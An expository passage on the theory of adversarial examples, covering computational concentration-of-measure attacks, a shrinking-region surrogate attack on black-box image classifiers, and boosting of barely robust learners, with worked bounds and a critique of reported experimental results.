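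For example, a classifier might take 10,000 fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, and err when there are at least 5,100 ones. The number of ones has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so the classifier errs on 2.3% of inputs. An attacker who can change up to 200 bits, or 2% of the input, can cause an error whenever there are at least 4,900 ones, which raises the error rate to 97.7%.

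In this example the attacker knows which bits to change. In general the error region may have any shape, and the classical theorem only proves that a nearby error exists. Random changes don't work, because flipping 200 bits at random shifts the number of ones by only about 14, and a typical input needs a shift of 100.

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed that an attacker can find the nearby error in polynomial time, a result they call computational concentration of measure. Their attacker has black-box access to the classifier, the true labels and a source of fresh random inputs. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) improved the algorithm so that it also works for very accurate classifiers.

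Both algorithms go through the coordinates once, from first to last. At each step, with the earlier coordinates fixed, the attacker estimates the probability p that a random completion of the input lands in the error region. The attacker does this by drawing many random completions and counting the errors.

The 2018 algorithm changes a coordinate in two cases. If some value would raise p by at least a threshold s, the attacker uses the value that raises it most. If the coordinate's actual value would lower p by at least s, the attacker also replaces it with the best value. Otherwise the coordinate stays as it is. The untouched coordinates then push p up and down at random in steps smaller than s, and over n coordinates these steps add up to something of order s√n. With s somewhat below 1/√n, they are unlikely to cancel a starting probability such as 1/2. Since p can never exceed 1, there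 is room for only about 1/s changes, which is of order √n. (Etesami and colleagues, in recounting the argument, print n/s instead, which would be more than the number of coordinates.)

This fails when the error region is small. In the coin example, p starts at 0.023 and the first bit shifts it by only 0.0005 either way, far below a threshold of 0.01. The attacker therefore doesn't change the early bits, and in most runs p drifts almost to zero before any bit shifts it enough to reach the threshold. A lower threshold would prevent this but allow more changes. Once ε falls below about 1/√n, the bound on the number of changes exceeds n and is vacuous.

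### Measuring influence by ratios

Etesami and colleagues measure changes in p as ratios instead of differences. Their attacker changes a coordinate if some value would multiply p by at least eˢ, or if the actual value would multiply it by e⁻ˢ or less. The first coin toss now counts for more, because a change of 0.0005 is 2.4% of 0.023. Under this rule, p also never drops to zero in one step, so in its ideal form, with p known exactly, the algorithm always ends in the error region.

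To count the changes, follow the number ln(1/p). It starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at 0, because p is 1 once the input is in the error region. Each change lowers it by at least s, relative to a baseline that rises on average by at most s²/2 per coordinate. Hence

s · (expected number of changes) − n · s²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

The best choice is s = √(2 ln(1/ε)/n), and it gives

expected number of changes ≤ √( 2n · ln(1/ε) )

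In the coin example, the bound is 275 bits, while an attacker who knew the rule would change about 100 bits on average. The next table applies the formula to other error rates.

| Error rate before the attack | Changes for n = 10,000 | Changes for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 215 | 2,146 |
| 1% | 303 | 3,035 |
| 0.01% | 429 | 4,292 |
| 0.0001% | 526 | 5,257 |

If the classifier's error rate falls from 1% to 0.0001%, the attacker needs only about 70% more changes. This is the main improvement over the 2018 result, which kept the number of changes near √n only for error rates that are constant or shrink very slowly as n grows. The new bound covers any error rate down to one over a polynomial in n, and it matches the classical theorem's bound up to a constant factor.

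The attack can require many queries. When p is tiny, random completions almost never hit the error region, and the attacker can't tell a small ratio from noise. Etesami and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm if p falls far below ε, and prove that this seldom happens. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, but the polynomial can be large. With n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, s is about 0.03, and estimating p to within 3% of its value takes roughly 100,000 completions, which the attacker must repeat at every coordinate for every input.

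Some of this querying is unavoidable. Etesami and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries if it fixes them all in advance or if it queries only inputs close to the original one. The attacker has to query distant inputs to learn which nearby change is worth making.

The attack's budget limits how many coordinates change but not how far each one moves, so a pixel may go from black to white. The pixels in real images also aren't independent, and Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

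The comparison with the adversaries of Cranko and colleagues is limited because the definitions differ. Their adversaries alter an input but keep its original label, whereas here an attack succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the altered input's true label. If the changes alter what the input really is, the classifier can be wrong about the new input while still giving the answer that was right for the old one. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that the various definitions coincide under natural conditions in practical problems such as image classification, where a small change doesn't turn one object into another. Nothing guarantees this for product distributions and √n changed coordinates.

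The same method works on training data, with training examples in place of coordinates. Suppose a learner trains on 60,000 examples and has a 1% chance of producing a classifier that fails on some chosen input. According to the formula, an attacker can make that failure almost certain by replacing at most about 743 examples, or 1.2% of the data, with other correctly labeled examples. But the attacker must now run the learner many times for each estimate of p.

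### Searching a region that shrinks

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) gives a guarantee for attacks on a classifier that the attacker can only query. Its contraction is different from the one in Theorem 12.

The attacker starts with an image x and a region around it in which each pixel may shift by at most α. The target classifier labels x and 299 similar images, and the attacker trains a small network, the surrogate, to reproduce these labels. Since the attacker has the surrogate's gradients, it is usually easy to find a nearby image that the surrogate misclassifies. This step is the weak part of the construction because an image that fools the surrogate may not fool the target.

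The attacker submits the candidate to the target. If the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, the attack has succeeded. If not, the attacker adds the candidate and the target's label to the surrogate's training data, retrains the surrogate and searches again. The next candidate must stay within the original region, and its distance from the current candidate can be at most t times the length of the last move, where t is a fixed number below 1. The distance between successive candidates therefore shrinks at least geometrically.

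The guarantee makes three assumptions about the surrogate. It must reproduce the target's label on every training image, with the score for that label exceeding every other score by more than 2m. Its scores must change by at most L per unit of pixel change. And in every round, the attacker must find an image in the current region that fools it. Then the attack succeeds after about

ln(Lα/m) / ln(1/t)

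rounds. With α = 0.125 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, t = 0.99, L = 10 and m = 0.1, this is about 250 rounds.

The proof concerns the round in which two successive candidates are less than m/L apart. Each of the surrogate's scores changes by less than m between them, so a label with a lead of 2m stays ahead, and the surrogate gives both candidates the same label. The later candidate fools the surrogate, so this label is wrong. The earlier candidate is in the training data, where the surrogate agrees with the target, so the target must have misclassified it too.

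The same reasoning shows that the three assumptions can't all hold for a target that is robust throughout the original region. If the target is right everywhere in that region, then once the region has shrunk enough, the attacker can no longer fool the surrogate, because it is right everywhere there too. In effect, the theorem guarantees that either the attack on the surrogate fails in some round or the attacker finds an error of the target. Chistyakova and Pautov point out that one can check the assumptions in practice, and the attacker sees whether the surrogate attack has failed. But such a failure doesn't prove the target robust, because by then the search covers only a small part of the original region.

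A smaller t would reduce the number of rounds. At t = 0.9, the example takes 24 rounds instead of 250, but the region also shrinks faster, so the attack on the surrogate is more likely to fail.

The formula resembles the call count of Theorem 12, with t in place of 1 − η, but the two quantities measure different things. A contraction brings any two inputs closer together, whereas here the attacker forces only the successive candidates for one image to get closer, and searches that start from two different images need not approach each other. The attacker also does not apply one fixed map, since each step depends on a surrogate retrained on all the earlier answers.

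Even with a fixed map, steps that shrink would not be enough for Theorem 12. For example, the earlier clipping map moves an input at most once but leaves most pairs of inputs as far apart as before.

In the ImageNet experiments, Chistyakova and Pautov allowed about 500 queries per image and attacked 100 images for each of two target networks. Their attack succeeded on every image, whether the target returned class probabilities or only a label. In the label-only tests, several rival methods also always succeeded, but they usually made larger changes. Against ResNet-50, the largest pixel change averaged 0.153 for their attack and 0.180 for the best rival.

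The guarantee may not explain this success. The first 300 queries go into the surrogate's initial training data, which leaves at most 200 rounds. With t = 0.99, 200 rounds are enough only if Lα/m is below about 7.5, and the paper gives no values for L or m.

The average pixel change exceeds the stated limit α of 0.125 in three of the four ImageNet tests, at 0.144, 0.153 and 0.165. The attack as described should stay within that limit, since it keeps every candidate in the original region, and Chistyakova and Pautov don't explain the difference. In practice they start ten searches at randomly shifted copies of x, and if the program measured the region from the shifted copy instead of from x, the total change could reach 0.25. The attack also needs a lot of computation, because each round retrains the surrogate for 100 passes over its data, and each image needs its own surrogate.

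### The learner's counterpart

Blum et al. study how to strengthen the learner instead of the adversary. They start with a learner whose classifiers are accurate on unaltered inputs but withstand an adversary on only a small fraction β of them, and they want a learner whose classifiers withstand the adversary on almost all inputs. They treat the starting learner as a black box that takes labelled examples and returns a classifier.

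Suppose the adversary may move an input by at most α. Blum et al. require a weak learner's classifier to keep its answer, on a fraction β of inputs, for every change of size up to 2α. This is stricter than the natural definition, which would only consider changes of size up to α.

The final predictor receives only the altered input z. It checks the classifier's label on every input within α of z, since any of them could be the original. If the labels all agree, the predictor outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains. The original is among the inputs checked, so any label the predictor outputs is the one the classifier gives the original. Because z is within α of the original, every input checked is within 2α of the original. If the classifier is constant out to that distance, the predictor never abstains.

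The algorithm then calls the learner again, but only on examples where an adversary could make every earlier classifier abstain. The final predictor is a cascade that outputs the prediction of the first classifier that doesn't abstain.

For example, let the positives be at 1 and the negatives at −1, in equal numbers, and let α be 0.9. The first classifier labels inputs above −0.9 "positive" and all others "negative". It labels every unaltered input correctly, and its label for the positives withstands shifts of up to 1.8, but a shift of just over 0.1 can make it mislabel the negatives. In the cascade, it outputs "positive" only when z is above 0. An adversary can make it abstain on every negative, so the second call to the learner receives only negatives, and the learner can return a classifier that always outputs "negative". Together, the two classifiers are correct on every input the adversary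 can produce.

Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − β of the remaining unprotected inputs, so after T rounds at most (1 − β)ᵀ are left. If each classifier is also wrong on a share e of the unaltered inputs it was trained for, these errors add at most e/β in total:

final robust error ≤ e/β + (1 − β)ᵀ

Let ε be the final robust error that the learner may have. Giving half of it to each term leads to e = βε/2 and

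T = ln(2/ε) / β

calls. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is 30 calls, and each classifier may be wrong on at most 0.5% of unaltered inputs. For ε = 0.01 it is 53 calls and 0.05%. As with a contraction, the count is logarithmic in the target and inversely proportional to the strength of the weak part. It avoids the squared edge in supervised boosting because each classifier answers only where it is safe, and no vote has to overcome wrong answers.

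Low error on unaltered inputs is a demanding requirement, but Blum et al. can relax it. They run the cascade only until its robust error is 1/3. It is then right on more than half of the altered inputs, so they can apply ordinary boosting. Each classifier may then have an error of up to β/6 on the inputs it was trained for, or 1.7% at β = 0.1, however small the final target error is.

The cascade also needs more examples than a single call does. At β = ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,200 times as large, because later rounds discard every example that an earlier classifier already protects. The call count also excludes the work of checking, for each altered input, whether a classifier is constant on a ball around it. For a neural network, that check can take far more computation than a prediction. Blum et al. report no experiments, and they leave open whether existing training methods would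 keep making progress on the examples that remain.

### Why robustness at the original radius is not enough

Requiring robustness out to 2α is reasonable even when the goal is only α, because Blum et al. prove that any learner that achieves the goal can be turned into one that meets the requirement. The conversion starts with a classifier whose robust error ε at radius α is below 1/4. It picks the label that the classifier gives more often among the inputs where it is robust, then extends that label to every input within 2α of a robust input with that label. The new classifier is wrong on at most 2ε of unaltered inputs and keeps its answer out to 2α on at least (1 − ε)/2 of them.

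In the earlier example, a cut-off at 0 withstands every shift of up to 0.9, but no input keeps its label under all shifts of up to 1.8. Moving the cut-off to −0.9 gives half the inputs a margin of 1.8 without reducing accuracy on unaltered data. A problem therefore has a strongly robust learner exactly when it has a barely robust one in this sense.

Robustness on a fraction β of examples at the original radius is enough only if β is above 1/2. Ordinary boosting then works, because a weighted majority of the predictors can be right on each altered input. When β is exactly 1/2, boosting can fail.

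Blum et al. prove this with infinitely many separate sites. Each site has a positive input, a negative input and a point between them to which the adversary can move either one. Only one of the two inputs ever occurs in the data, and its label is the correct label for the middle point. A learner that ignores the data can label all the positive and negative inputs correctly and toss a coin for every middle point. It makes no errors on unaltered inputs and is robust on half of them on average. But at a site missing from the training data, no learner can tell which input will occur, so none can guarantee a robust error below 1/2. Calling the weak learner repeatedly and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because each call only produces another set of coin tosses.
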